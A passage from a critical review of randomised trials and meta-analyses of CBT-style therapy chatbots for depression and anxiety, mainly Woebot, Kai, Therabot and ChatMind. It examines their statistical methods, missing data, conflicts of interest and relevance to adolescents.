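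Gleason and colleagues defend the short course on the grounds that brief CBT, even a single session, has helped young people in other studies, and that the average course of CBT in ordinary practice is under four sessions. This is a good argument that the comparison was realistic, but a weaker one that these four sessions worked, which the trial depended on. A third group on a waiting list would have shown whether they did. The clinic already had a waiting list for individual treatment, so such a group might have been feasible, although the researchers may have been reluctant to leave depressed teenagers with nothing for a month.

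### Missing answers and a small sample

Forty of the 141 patients (28%) had no complete PHQ-8 score at week four. For 12 of them, the survey software had failed to send a reminder, which is fairly harmless because the fault was unrelated to how they felt. The other 28 skipped some or all of the questions, and may have been doing better or worse than the patients who answered every question.

Gleason and colleagues filled in missing scores by multiple imputation. Software predicts each missing score from what is known about the patient, such as age, starting scores and weeks of participation, and adds some random variation. It repeats this to produce several complete versions of the data, in this case five. Researchers should then analyse each version separately and combine the results. The final interval is wider when results differ between versions, because those differences reflect uncertainty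 in the predictions.

The researchers instead averaged the five versions into one and analysed it as though all 141 patients had answered. This discards the differences between the versions and makes the interval too narrow. The published interval shrinks from 4.1 points wide with the 101 complete questionnaires to about 3.3 with 40 predicted scores added, but predicted scores cannot add enough information to narrow it that much.

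This mistake probably did not change the verdict, since the chatbot also passed among the 101 patients who needed no predictions. The larger risk is that the missing patients differed from those who answered. By a rough calculation, if the missing group CBT patients did as well as the group CBT patients who answered, the missing chatbot patients would have had to average about 13.5 on the PHQ-8 for the upper limit to reach 2. That is nearly 5 points worse than the chatbot patients who answered, which is possible but would be a very lopsided pattern.

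Recruitment also fell short. The researchers planned to enrol 260 patients to get 172 usable results, but they ended with 101. Some teenagers did not want to join another video group in 2022, and three left after being assigned to one. Gleason and colleagues point out that a small sample widens the confidence interval and makes a noninferiority test harder to pass. They are right, so the shortfall is no reason to doubt that the chatbot passed.

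There is reason to doubt the subgroup findings. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may be particularly effective for Black adolescents and for girls. For the 52 non-Hispanic Black patients, the effect size was 0.36 in the chatbot's favour, but the interval ran from 0.90 in its favour to 0.19 against it. The effect for girls was smaller and equally uncertain.

The published depression scores also stop at week four. The protocol scheduled another PHQ-8 at week eight, a month after both treatments ended, but Gleason and colleagues describe that assessment as a safety check and give no depression scores for it. It is therefore unknown whether the improvement lasted even a month.

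### Harms and the company's role

The researchers recorded four adverse events, two in each group. In the CBT group, two patients' symptoms worsened, and one of them had injured themselves without suicidal intent. In the chatbot group, one patient's anxiety worsened and another had intrusive thoughts. Both said they missed the chatbot, which they had lost access to at week four. The researchers classed none of the events as serious and attributed none to the treatments. The app's crisis detection raised three alerts, all false.

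None of the 71 users had a serious event, which is mildly reassuring, but the trial was far too small to detect rare harms. The true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The researchers also excluded the patients most at risk, and the PHQ-8 has no question about suicidal thoughts.

Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot, was closely involved in the trial, and its staff wrote the paper with hospital staff. The last-named author, Athena Robinson, helped design and supervise the trial and was Woebot Health's chief clinical officer, according to a company statement reposted on vbdata.cn. At least two of the three people who did the statistical analysis, Megan Flom and Valerie Forman-Hoffman, are also listed as Woebot Health staff in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a paper on the company's own trial of a generative chatbot.

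None of this makes the result wrong, and the researchers submitted their plan to a journal while the trial was still recruiting. But people with a stake in the outcome chose the margin, changed the comparison and handled the missing data. Other researchers cannot easily check these choices, because Chiauzzi and colleagues describe the data as confidential and partly proprietary, and the owner decides who can see them. The patients and staff also knew who was getting which treatment, and the patients scored their own symptoms. Only study participants could use this version of Woebot, and the company has since withdrawn the Woebot app.

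### The other Woebot trials

Nicol, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the first of these trials, reported in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*. They recruited 18 people aged 13 to 17 through paediatric practices around St Louis between October 2020 and April 2021. They assigned ten to Woebot for Adolescents and eight to a waiting list, and later removed one waiting-list participant, whose records showed neither depression nor anxiety.

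After four weeks, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 3.3 points with the app (from 10.1 to 6.8) and by 2 points on the waiting list (from 14.9 to 12.9). The reported effect size of 0.98 would be very large, but it compares only the final scores. The waiting-list group was already 4.8 points worse at the start, which accounts for most of the 6.1-point gap at week four. Everyone also received ordinary care from their own doctor, which for 11 of the 17 included a plan for antidepressants. Nicol and colleagues say that the pilot could not establish whether the app works.

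The pilot is more informative about risk. It used the full PHQ-9, and ten of the 17 teenagers triggered at least one alert for suicidal thoughts, even though the researchers had excluded anyone whose parent reported a history of severe depression.

A much larger Woebot trial could have supplied the comparison that the hospital trial lacks. Its registry record, Woebot Health's *Digital Therapeutic vs Psychoeducation for Management of Mild to Moderate Depression* (NCT04985331), lists 246 participants aged 16 and 17 with PHQ-8 scores between 5 and 19. The trial compared the chatbot with a series of PDF files about depression, anxiety, stress and common coping skills. The PDFs are an easy comparison to beat, but they would at least show how much scores fall when teenagers get only information.

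The trial ran from August 2021 to January 2022, and Woebot Health last updated the record the day after the trial ended. The company presented results in November 2022 at the annual conference of the Association for Behavioral and Cognitive Therapies in New York, where, according to a Woebot Health reference list, the trial was called the Headway Study. No journal article appears to have followed. Gleason and colleagues cite the presentation as preliminary evidence that Woebot reduces depression in adolescents and used the spread of the trial's scores to plan their own sample size, but they do not give its result.

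The largest randomised trial of a CBT chatbot with under-18s finished almost five years ago, and outsiders still cannot assess it. There could be an innocent reason, such as a small company having other priorities. However, companies have less incentive to write up disappointing results, so the published trials alone may give too favourable a picture.

Woebot was also tested in a third comparison with educational material, this time in an app. The registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Digital Therapeutic vs Educational App for Depression Among Adolescents*, shows that the trial stopped with six participants.

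### A Japanese trial that produced no data

Recruitment failed even more badly in Japan. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, 2025) describes an attempt to test the chatbot emol with 12- to 18-year-olds waiting for a psychiatric appointment. At one of the four hospitals, the wait was eight months.

Emol is based on acceptance and commitment therapy, which is related to CBT. It teaches people to notice a distressing thought without fighting it and to act on what they value, whereas in classic CBT they examine whether the thought is accurate. Emol delivers the therapy in eight weekly sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, which follow a preset order and feature a character called Roku. The comparison group would have had only a website with short videos about mental health, which the chatbot group could also use.

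The researchers wanted 60 participants, but the trial produced no usable results. They invited 96 patients between October 2023 and June 2024, of whom eight expressed interest and three consented. One of the three panicked on the morning of her first online interview and withdrew, another objected to keeping a diary, and the third started medication elsewhere and no longer qualified.

Taking part in the trial involved much more than using a chatbot, so depressed teenagers who declined may still have been willing to use one. Participants had to attend weekly video assessments, let the researchers record and analyse their voices, and write in a diary within two hours of waking, with a pencil that measured writing pressure. Fujita's team suspects that these demands, and worries about privacy, put people off. Families who already had an appointment with a psychiatrist may also have seen little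 point in an app. The researchers did not systematically interview those who declined, so nobody knows which of these reasons mattered most.

Even with 60 participants, the trial would probably have missed a realistic benefit. The researchers planned for a difference of 7 points on the PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 0.7. That is more than twice what face-to-face CBT typically achieves for depression in this age group. The chatbot's maker supplied it at a discount, and the maker of the pencil contributed funding.

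### A school study without a comparison group

A chatbot reaches teenagers much more easily when a school hands it out in class. In *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025) followed pupils aged 10 to 18 at five public schools in Texas and New Mexico in the first half of 2024. Alongside is a hybrid chatbot that combines CBT with several other approaches and is meant for all pupils, with or without a diagnosis.

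Of 3,419 eligible pupils, 2,804 signed in, and about 1,100 agreed to share their data and filled in the first questionnaires. The researchers counted only pupils who completed at least one chat beyond the introductory session. Of these, 116 pupils aged 11 to 18 returned questionnaires after three months, and only 26 returned them at all three time points.

The main outcome was a distress score from 0 to 40. Among the 43 pupils with complete scores at one month, it fell from 14.3 to 12.4, a small change that was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Among the 85 with complete scores at three months, it fell from 14.7 to 14.1, which could easily have been chance. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly at either point. Hopelessness fell at three months but not at one. The researchers ran 12 before-and-after tests on the full sample and found two significant results, so at least one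 may be due to chance.

The averages don't show that, by three months, ten of the 85 pupils had improved and nine had got worse by more than the questionnaire's margin of error. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether Alongside caused any of these changes, or whether more pupils would have got worse without it. Cohen and colleagues note that the three-month questionnaires coincided with state exams, which could have raised distress and hidden a benefit.

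Pupils who started with high distress improved more, by 3.2 points at three months. The researchers treat this as a promising sign, but one would expect the same from any group chosen for its high scores, such as the more depressed patients in the hospital trial.

The study is more useful as a record of what happens when a school introduces such a program. At one school, more than 36% of pupils screened positive for thoughts of harming themselves. The counsellors could not keep up with the required follow-up, and the school became hesitant to press pupils to complete more questionnaires. A chatbot meant to relieve overstretched staff can therefore add to their work at first by identifying pupils in trouble whom nobody had noticed. Being identified may be the program's greatest benefit for those pupils, provided that someone is available to respond.

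### Generative chatbots

The Alongside study seems to be the closest thing to a published outcome study of a generative CBT chatbot with under-18s. No randomised trial in this age group appears to have been published. Høgsdal and colleagues searched four databases in November 2025 for studies of generative mental health apps with people aged 11 to 24 and found five. Two were randomised, and in both the participants' average age was over 20. Apart from the Alongside study, only one of the five is known to have included anyone under 18. In that study, 15 people aged 15 to 24 reported how usable they found an app for preventing gun violence, but the study did not measure whether their mental health improved.

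In a broader review published in September 2026, *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, Mohd Yaacob, Doheir and colleagues also judge the evidence too preliminary to draw conclusions about effectiveness. They mention at least one randomised chatbot trial with under-18s, but it concerned body image.

New studies in 2026 have not filled the gap in trials with adolescents. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann et al., 2026) describes a chatbot designed for young people but tested on artificial users. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 185 adults, and *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru et al., 2026) describes adding a chatbot to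 group CBT for university students. A trial with adolescents may be under way, since reviews of published work would miss one that is registered or still recruiting. Researchers have practical reasons to start with university students, who can consent for themselves and are easy to recruit on campus.

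## Trials with university students and adults

Most of the evidence on therapy chatbots comes from people over 18, particularly university students. Several of these trials are larger than those with adolescents. Some tested generative chatbots. The earliest trial was small, but later researchers have relied on it heavily.

### The 2017 Woebot trial

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media page. Of these, 34 used Woebot for two weeks. The other 36 received a link to an e-book about depression in college students, which describes symptoms and treatments but does not teach CBT.

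At the end of the trial, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.7, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, and among participants who answered the final questionnaires, it fell by a similar amount in both.

As far as its researchers knew, this was the first randomised trial of a text chatbot designed for therapy, which helps explain why later papers rely on it. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a 2025 review, still begins its account of trial results with the trial's figure of 0.44. Some papers overstate what the trial found. In *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite it as evidence that a chatbot reduced both depression and anxiety.

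The depression result is itself weak. The e-book group lost 31% of its participants, compared with 9% of the Woebot group, so the researchers had to estimate many of the comparison scores. Within the Woebot group, the PHQ-9 item that improved most was restlessness or slowed movement (2.09 standard deviations), while "feeling down" improved by only 0.14. The anxiety scores are also odd, because the groups started at 18 and 19 out of a possible 21, whereas patients in the hospital trial of Woebot for Adolescents started at about 11. Either these volunteers were extraordinarily anxious or someone scored the questionnaire wrongly.

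Some of the paper's authors worked for Woebot's maker. The researchers did not register the trial because they considered the students a nonclinical population, although nearly half had at least moderately severe depression scores. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledged that the e-book was a limited comparison. It contained no CBT, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of conversation from that of the exercises. They recommended that the next trial use an interactive online CBT course as the comparison, run for longer and include follow-up.

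### Kai against group therapy and a waiting list

The Kai trial had 14 times as many participants, a longer course of treatment and two comparison groups. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues in April 2026, reports on 995 distressed university students in Israel. The researchers randomly assigned 336 to the chatbot Kai, 331 to group therapy and 328 to a waiting list, each for 12 weeks. The trial was open to students aged 18 to 35, and the participants' average age was 23.

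Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines structured exercises with open conversation generated by a language model, and it prompts users each morning and evening. In a second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) list Kai's content as CBT, acceptance and commitment therapy, mindfulness, positive psychology and dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate and manage strong emotions. Because Kai mixes these approaches, CBT may be only part of the reason for any benefit.

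The group therapy used a similar mix. A clinical psychologist led 12 weekly 90-minute sessions for about 20 students at a time, or about four and a half minutes per student in each session if the time were shared equally. The groups in the hospital trial of Woebot had at most ten members.

To enter the trial, students had to score above a cut-off on a short distress questionnaire. The researchers excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. The average student started in the mild range for both anxiety and depression. The second paper, which covers 977 of the students, gives each group's average scores:

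| Average score | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety) at the start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| GAD-7 after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Change in GAD-7 | −0.91 | +1.18 | +1.16 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) at the start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| PHQ-9 after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |
| Change in PHQ-9 | −0.92 | −0.27 | +0.99 |

Kai's users improved by less than one point on each questionnaire. Anxiety rose in both comparison groups, and depression rose in the waiting-list group. On both measures, more than half of Kai's advantage over the waiting-list group comes from that group getting worse.

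The main paper reports that advantage as 2.15 points for anxiety (95% interval 1.65 to 2.65) and 1.99 points for depression (1.35 to 2.63). Dividing by the spread of the students' starting scores gives effect sizes of roughly 0.44 and 0.39. These are respectable for a program that needs no therapist in the conversation, though a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

The rise in the comparison groups does not invalidate the result, because random assignment means that all three groups lived through the same events, and keeping students steady through a bad few months is a benefit. Shoshani told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the trial took place during a prolonged period of national stress and regional instability, which probably affected the students' emotions. Disappointment at being on the waiting list may also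 have contributed to the rise, because every outcome was self-reported. The gap might have been smaller in calmer conditions or if clinicians had rated the outcome.

### What the group therapy did for anxiety

Kai's advantage on the GAD-7 was 2.17 points over group therapy and 2.15 points over the waiting list. Eighteen hours of group therapy with a psychologist therefore did no more for these students' anxiety than waiting did. Poor attendance does not explain this, since students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions.

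Reichman University's press release *Therapy at your fingertips* says that Kai "even outperformed human-led group therapy" in reducing anxiety. Kai did outperform the group therapy in this trial. But CBT with a human therapist normally beats a waiting list for anxiety, and this group therapy didn't, so it is a poor stand-in for therapy in general. The sessions may have been too crowded, or too infrequent for students under that much stress.

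In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani says she would not describe the result as AI being better than therapy. She thinks Kai's availability at any hour explains the gap, because anxiety tends to spike at night or before an exam. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, and the gap could also be due to Kai being more personal than a group of 20.

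Depression provides a better comparison because the group therapy did help with it. Shoshani and colleagues report that students in the groups ended 1.25 points better off than those on the waiting list. Kai's lead over group therapy was only 0.65 points, which did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance, so the trial found no clear advantage for the chatbot.

Kai's advantage looks larger in recovery rates than in average scores. Among students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 57.9% of those using Kai fell below 10, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. A student who goes from 10 to 9 counts as recovered, although she would barely notice the change. Even so, the difference is large, and about half of the Kai users who started at 10 or more and answered again three months later were below 10. For depression, the recovery rates had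 moved closer together by then (51% for Kai, 38% for group therapy and 37% for the waiting list), and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

The average differences lasted better. Three months after treatment, Kai's users still scored 2.08 points lower for anxiety and 1.79 points lower for depression than the waiting-list group, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). About 35% of each of the three groups had stopped answering by then. The similar dropout rates are reassuring, but different kinds of students may have left each group.

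### The trial and its registration

Registering a trial before it starts lets readers check whether the researchers later changed the plan. The second Kai paper calls the trial pre-registered and says data collection began on 10 April. However, the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), is dated 12 May 2025 and marks the trial as not prospectively registered.

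Recruitment was probably over by the time the researchers registered the trial. According to the main paper, the last three-month follow-up ended on 27 October. Counting back three months and then 12 weeks gives a latest starting date of about 4 May. But nobody could have completed the 12 weeks before late June, so the researchers did not choose their outcomes after seeing the final scores.

The registration lists six primary outcomes, including substance use, which the researchers predicted Kai would reduce more than either group therapy or waiting. The main paper's abstract lists five primary outcomes and omits substance use, and the second paper has no result for it either. The researchers may be saving it for another article. Until they publish it, readers can't rule out that one of the trial's main predictions failed.

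The registration also describes a second planned experiment, which would compare Kai with weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service, again with a waiting list. This would be more informative than the first experiment because individual counselling is much closer to what people mean by therapy than a group of 20 is. No results appear to be public.

The two papers also give different numbers of randomised students, 995 and 977, without explaining the difference. It hardly affects the results, since the second paper's advantages for anxiety are 2.10 and 2.08 points instead of 2.17 and 2.15. A larger concern is that Shoshani, who led the trial, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. According to the second paper, the research assistant who randomised the students had no ties to the company, and the analysts did not know which group was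 which. These protections are useful but do not cover decisions about which outcomes to publish.

The trial seems to have undercounted harm. ReachMD reports no serious adverse events and only brief increases in distress, in four of Kai's users and five students in group therapy. Yet the average anxiety score in group therapy rose by more than a point over the 12 weeks, so many more than five students must have got worse. The researchers evidently counted as adverse events only what someone noticed and reported, not worsening questionnaire scores.

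Dolan reports that Kai's users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted in the registration. If a mildly anxious student now feels better, not seeking therapy may save a therapist's time. It would be a bad outcome for a student with post-traumatic stress, because Kai improved those symptoms no more than waiting did.

### Therabot and the word "automated"

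Participants in the Therabot trial were more clearly unwell. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth enrolled 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* reports that 106 of them got Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it for the first four, while the other 104 were put on a waitlist.

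After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is larger than in the Kai trial, and Therabot's users still had lower scores at eight weeks. Anxiety and eating symptoms also improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

The two waiting-list groups had very different results. Untreated people in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points, nearly three times as much as Kai's users did with treatment. People who are very low when they join a trial have more room to recover, whereas the Israeli students started with mild symptoms and lived through a stressful summer. Comparing before-and-after changes across trials is therefore a poor way to judge which chatbot is better. Neither trial included an attention control, so some of each benefit may come from having something to talk to every day.

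Therabot was automated in the sense that software wrote its replies, but staff monitored its messages during the trial. The software probably accounts for most of the improvement in symptoms, since it conducted the conversations. The safety record depended on both the software and the staff, so it does not show how safe the program would be if a school gave it to pupils without monitoring.

Several other trials also had human oversight. Kai's software flags messages that suggest acute distress, and licensed clinicians review them and can contact the user. Reichman University describes a human support team on duty 24 hours a day. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, reports that moderators watched the conversations in a Chinese trial of the chatbot Emohaa. As early as 2017, Woebot told its users that a psychologist was monitoring activity,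 though not in real time.

Staff can also control when people use a chatbot. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a 2026 trial with young adults, researchers opened the chatbot only for scheduled sessions. This makes the comparison with a therapist fairer, but it removes the round-the-clock access that Shoshani considers Kai's main strength.

### ChatMind against ChatGPT

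The ChatMind trial came closer to full automation. Kuta and colleagues tested whether a chatbot designed for therapy helps more than an ordinary one by randomly assigning adults to ChatMind, an ordinary chatbot, or a group that only filled in questionnaires. ChatMind is generative and follows solution-focused brief therapy rather than CBT. This therapy spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps the person find a small next step. When ChatMind's software detected talk of suicide or self-harm, it directed the user to a national helpline.

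The researchers analysed data from 147 people, with an average age of 38. For three weeks, 44 were to complete three ChatMind sessions a week, and 60 were to talk to ChatGPT three times a week for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 got neither.

| Comparison | Difference in PHQ-9 change | 95% interval for the effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against questionnaires only | −2.67 | −0.84 to −0.11 |
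| ChatGPT against questionnaires only | −2.47 | −0.82 to −0.06 |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | −0.19 | −0.46 to 0.39 |

Both chatbots did better than questionnaires alone on the PHQ-9, by nearly the same amount. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life. The ChatMind result on the PHQ-9 was only just significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.046). The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test with the same correction would have given a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05.

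The trial was too small to establish that the therapy design adds nothing. The interval for the difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 points against it. A difference at either extreme would be nearly as large as the benefit of using a chatbot at all. Neither program would have passed a noninferiority test against the other, even with the generous 2-point margin used in the hospital trial of Woebot.

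Kuta and colleagues describe their study as a pilot and planned the sample to detect a very large effect of 1.24. By a standard rough calculation, comparing 44 people with 60 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.55 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two chatbots would take about 400 people in each group. Dropout further reduced the chance of detecting a difference, since only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey.

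The trial suggests that ChatMind has no very large advantage over ChatGPT for adults like these. In the Chinese trial, by contrast, the CBT chatbot XiaoE beat a generic chatbot, but that chatbot was a different product from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its users received instructions to treat it as a therapist and reminders twice a week, which people using ChatGPT on their own don't get. The researchers recorded no safety incidents, but with 60 ChatGPT users and no one in psychiatric treatment, they could easily have missed a rare harm.

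Recruitment probably favoured both chatbots. Some participants came through VOS, a well-being app whose parent company also owns ChatMind, and on average they already viewed AI therapy favourably. All participants knew which group they were in.

### Psy-Bot, Douyin and Lumen

Wang and colleagues tested Psy-Bot, a program that is more recognisably CBT. They built it for Chinese university students and adapted it to local norms, for example by using indirect language about emotion and addressing the fear of losing face. They assigned 50 students to seven daily lessons of 20 to 30 minutes and 50 to a waiting list.

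In the Psy-Bot group, depression fell by 0.71 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.60, while neither changed significantly in the waiting-list group. The trial found no effect on anxiety, even though one of the seven lessons was about managing it. Students under financial stress benefited most, but Wang and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory. Students completed the last questionnaire on day seven, so the trial did not test whether the improvements lasted.

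The Douyin trial is larger but has less to do with CBT. Douyin is a Chinese video app with a built-in companion chatbot that offers sympathy and keeps the conversation on the present. Høgsdal and colleagues report that the trial included 657 students with an average age of 20.6, and that the chatbot had small effects compared with a waiting list after two and four weeks. They judged that the study met two of their five quality criteria. If a sympathetic chatbot with no course of therapy can do better than a waiting list, the same result for a CBT chatbot is not good evidence that its CBT works.

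Lumen is a voice coach that takes adults through eight sessions of problem-solving treatment, in which they define a problem, list possible solutions and try one. *Effects of a virtual voice-based coach delivering problem-solving treatment on emotional distress* describes a pilot with 63 adults, of whom 42 used Lumen and 21 were on a waiting list. Depression and anxiety fell by about half a standard deviation in the Lumen group relative to the waiting list. Brain scans were consistent with this result, as activity in a region involved in cognitive control fell in the Lumen group and rose in the other, but the sample was too small for the scans to be strong evidence.

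Lumen sometimes could not interpret what participants said, a problem that typing avoids. *Association Between User Interaction and Treatment Response of a Voice-Based Coach* found that these breakdowns averaged 6.5 at the start and 2.3 in later sessions, perhaps because people learned how to talk to Lumen.

The follow-up trial has a better design than most. Veeva, which republishes trial registrations, lists about 200 adults in three groups: 100 with Lumen, 50 with a human coach and 50 on a waiting list. Lumen and the coach deliver the same treatment, so a difference between their groups would reflect the method of delivery. Comparing them with the waiting list would show whether the treatment worked at all, which the hospital trial of Woebot could not show.

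### From a student to a 14-year-old

Results from university students probably carry over fairly well to 17-year-olds in their last year of school, who have a lot in common with 18-year-olds in their first year of university. They are a much weaker guide to how a chatbot would affect 14-year-olds.

Face-to-face therapy for depression seems to work less well in under-18s, which is one reason for caution. Its average effect in this group is a little under a third of a standard deviation, compared with half or more in research not specific to adolescents. These averages come from different mixes of trials, so the ratio between them is rough. But if Kai's effect of 0.39 on depression were smaller in teenagers by the same proportion, it would be about 0.2, and a trial would need hundreds of teenagers in each group to detect it.

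Developmental differences may be part of the explanation. Many 14-year-olds can manage cognitive restructuring with help, but they have had less practice at questioning their own thoughts than a 23-year-old psychology student. A chatbot may not detect when a user has filled in the boxes without understanding the idea. The content would also need rewriting. For example, one of Psy-Bot's seven days covers money worries, which a 14-year-old may share but can seldom do much about.

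These programs also require users to read and write. Kai's users, all of whom had got into university, wrote an average of more than 1,600 words a week, and those who wrote more messages tended to improve more. In the ChatMind trial, two-thirds of participants had a bachelor's degree or higher. A teenager who reads slowly or hates writing might get very little from them. Buttons and speech would reduce this problem, but buttons limit what she can say, and Lumen's early sessions suggest that speech leads to misunderstandings.

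Parents affect a young person's treatment in ways the adult trials could not detect. The students chose to take part and could act on what they decided in a session. A 14-year-old may be using the chatbot because her mother installed it. If a session ends with a plan to see a friend on Saturday, she may need permission, money and a lift. She may also write less honestly about a row at home if she thinks her parents can read her phone.

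Kai could lose some of its usefulness in schools that collect pupils' phones. If Shoshani is right that help in the moment matters most for anxiety, these pupils lose access to it when they may need it most, such as before a test or when they have nobody to sit with at lunch. Schools also have an advantage over universities because teachers and counsellors see the same pupils every day. However, staff may struggle to follow up with everyone a chatbot identifies, as in the Alongside study.

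Adult results are least helpful for assessing risk in young people. The Kai trial excluded students who were acutely suicidal, and the ChatMind trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Alerts in the small Woebot pilot showed that screening may not remove that risk among teenagers. Depression in adolescents can also appear as irritability more than sadness, so a program trained on adults' messages might classify "everyone is so annoying" as a bad mood and fail to follow up.

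Even when the program detects the danger, trials with adults offer little guidance on what should happen next for a minor. ChatMind referred its users to a helpline, and Kai's clinicians could contact a student directly. With a 14-year-old, someone usually has to tell a parent, and sometimes she is afraid of that parent.

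## What pooled trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average, which is useful for chatbots because most of the trials are too small to be convincing alone. Four recent meta-analyses all found that chatbots reduce symptoms of depression, by about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations on average. Their results for anxiety range from almost nothing to 0.37. None of the four includes the hospital trial of Woebot for Adolescents or the Kai trial, and they contain very few people under 18.

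### How the average is calculated

Meta-analysts give larger trials more weight because their results are more reliable. They weight each trial by 1 divided by its variance, which measures how far chance could have moved its result. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of participants, so a trial of 500 people gets about 20 times the weight of a trial of 25.

That rule assumes that every trial measures the same true effect, which is unlikely when one trial is of students and another is of new mothers. Most reviewers therefore use a random-effects model, in which a trial's weight is 1 / (v + τ²), where v is the trial's own variance and τ² (tau squared) is an estimate of how much the true effects vary between trials. Adding the same τ² to every trial's variance makes the weights more equal.

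How a meta-analysis weights its trials can change the result. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 adults, 487 of them in a single trial in Malawi. The results for anxiety varied no more than chance would produce, so the estimated variance between trials (τ²) was effectively zero, and the Malawi trial got about 42% of the weight, judging by the group sizes. For depression, τ² was 0.077, which cut the Malawi trial's weight to about 15%. Because that trial found almost no effect on depression (0.07), reducing its weight raised the average. The random-effects average is 0.40, while weighting by the variance within each trial alone would give about 0.26.

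Heterogeneity is variation between trials beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure, I², compares the observed variation (Q) with that expected from chance, which is the number of trials minus one. With ten trials and a Q of 39.64, I² is (39.64 − 9) / 39.64, or 77%.

A high I² suggests that the average effect may not describe any particular chatbot well, but it doesn't measure how far the effects differ. A prediction interval does this by estimating the range in which the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found an average effect on depression of 0.55 across 27 trials. The confidence interval is fairly narrow (0.40 to 0.70), but the prediction interval runs from 1.23 in the chatbot's favour to 0.13 against it. A school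 choosing a CBT chatbot could therefore get one that helps a lot or one that doesn't help at all.

### The effect on depression

*Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People*, by Yi Feng and colleagues, comes closest to covering adolescents. Ten of its 15 trials measured depression, and their average effect was 0.50 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.82). The average rose to 0.61 (0.35 to 0.86) when the reviewers removed one outlier, a trial of Manage Your Life Online, a problem-solving program that students used for about 15 minutes.

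The abstract wrongly describes 0.61 as the result "after adjustment for publication bias". According to the results section, the check for publication bias found nothing to adjust, and the whole increase came from dropping the outlier. Adjusting for publication bias usually lowers an average, so readers of the abstract will probably take 0.61 for a cautious figure when it is the higher of the two estimates. The reviewers could reasonably have excluded a trial of a 15-minute session, but they had not registered a plan in advance, and they dropped this one because of its result.

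Gong and colleagues also tried removing outliers, which raised their average effect for depression from 0.55 to 0.65. Most of the trials they removed from the depression and anxiety analyses had active control groups, so this excluded some of the harder tests.

| Review | Trials and participants | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Feng and colleagues | 15 trials, average age 12 to 25 | AI-driven, CBT or not | 0.50, or 0.61 without an outlier | 0.42, or 0.17 without an outlier (neither significant) |
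| Xinyu Feng and colleagues | 31 trials (26 pooled), mostly aged 15 to 39 | Scripted, retrieval-based and generative, CBT or not | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 trials, adults | AI-based CBT | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 trials, adults with at least mild symptoms | CBT, just over half of them scripted | 0.55 | 0.26 |

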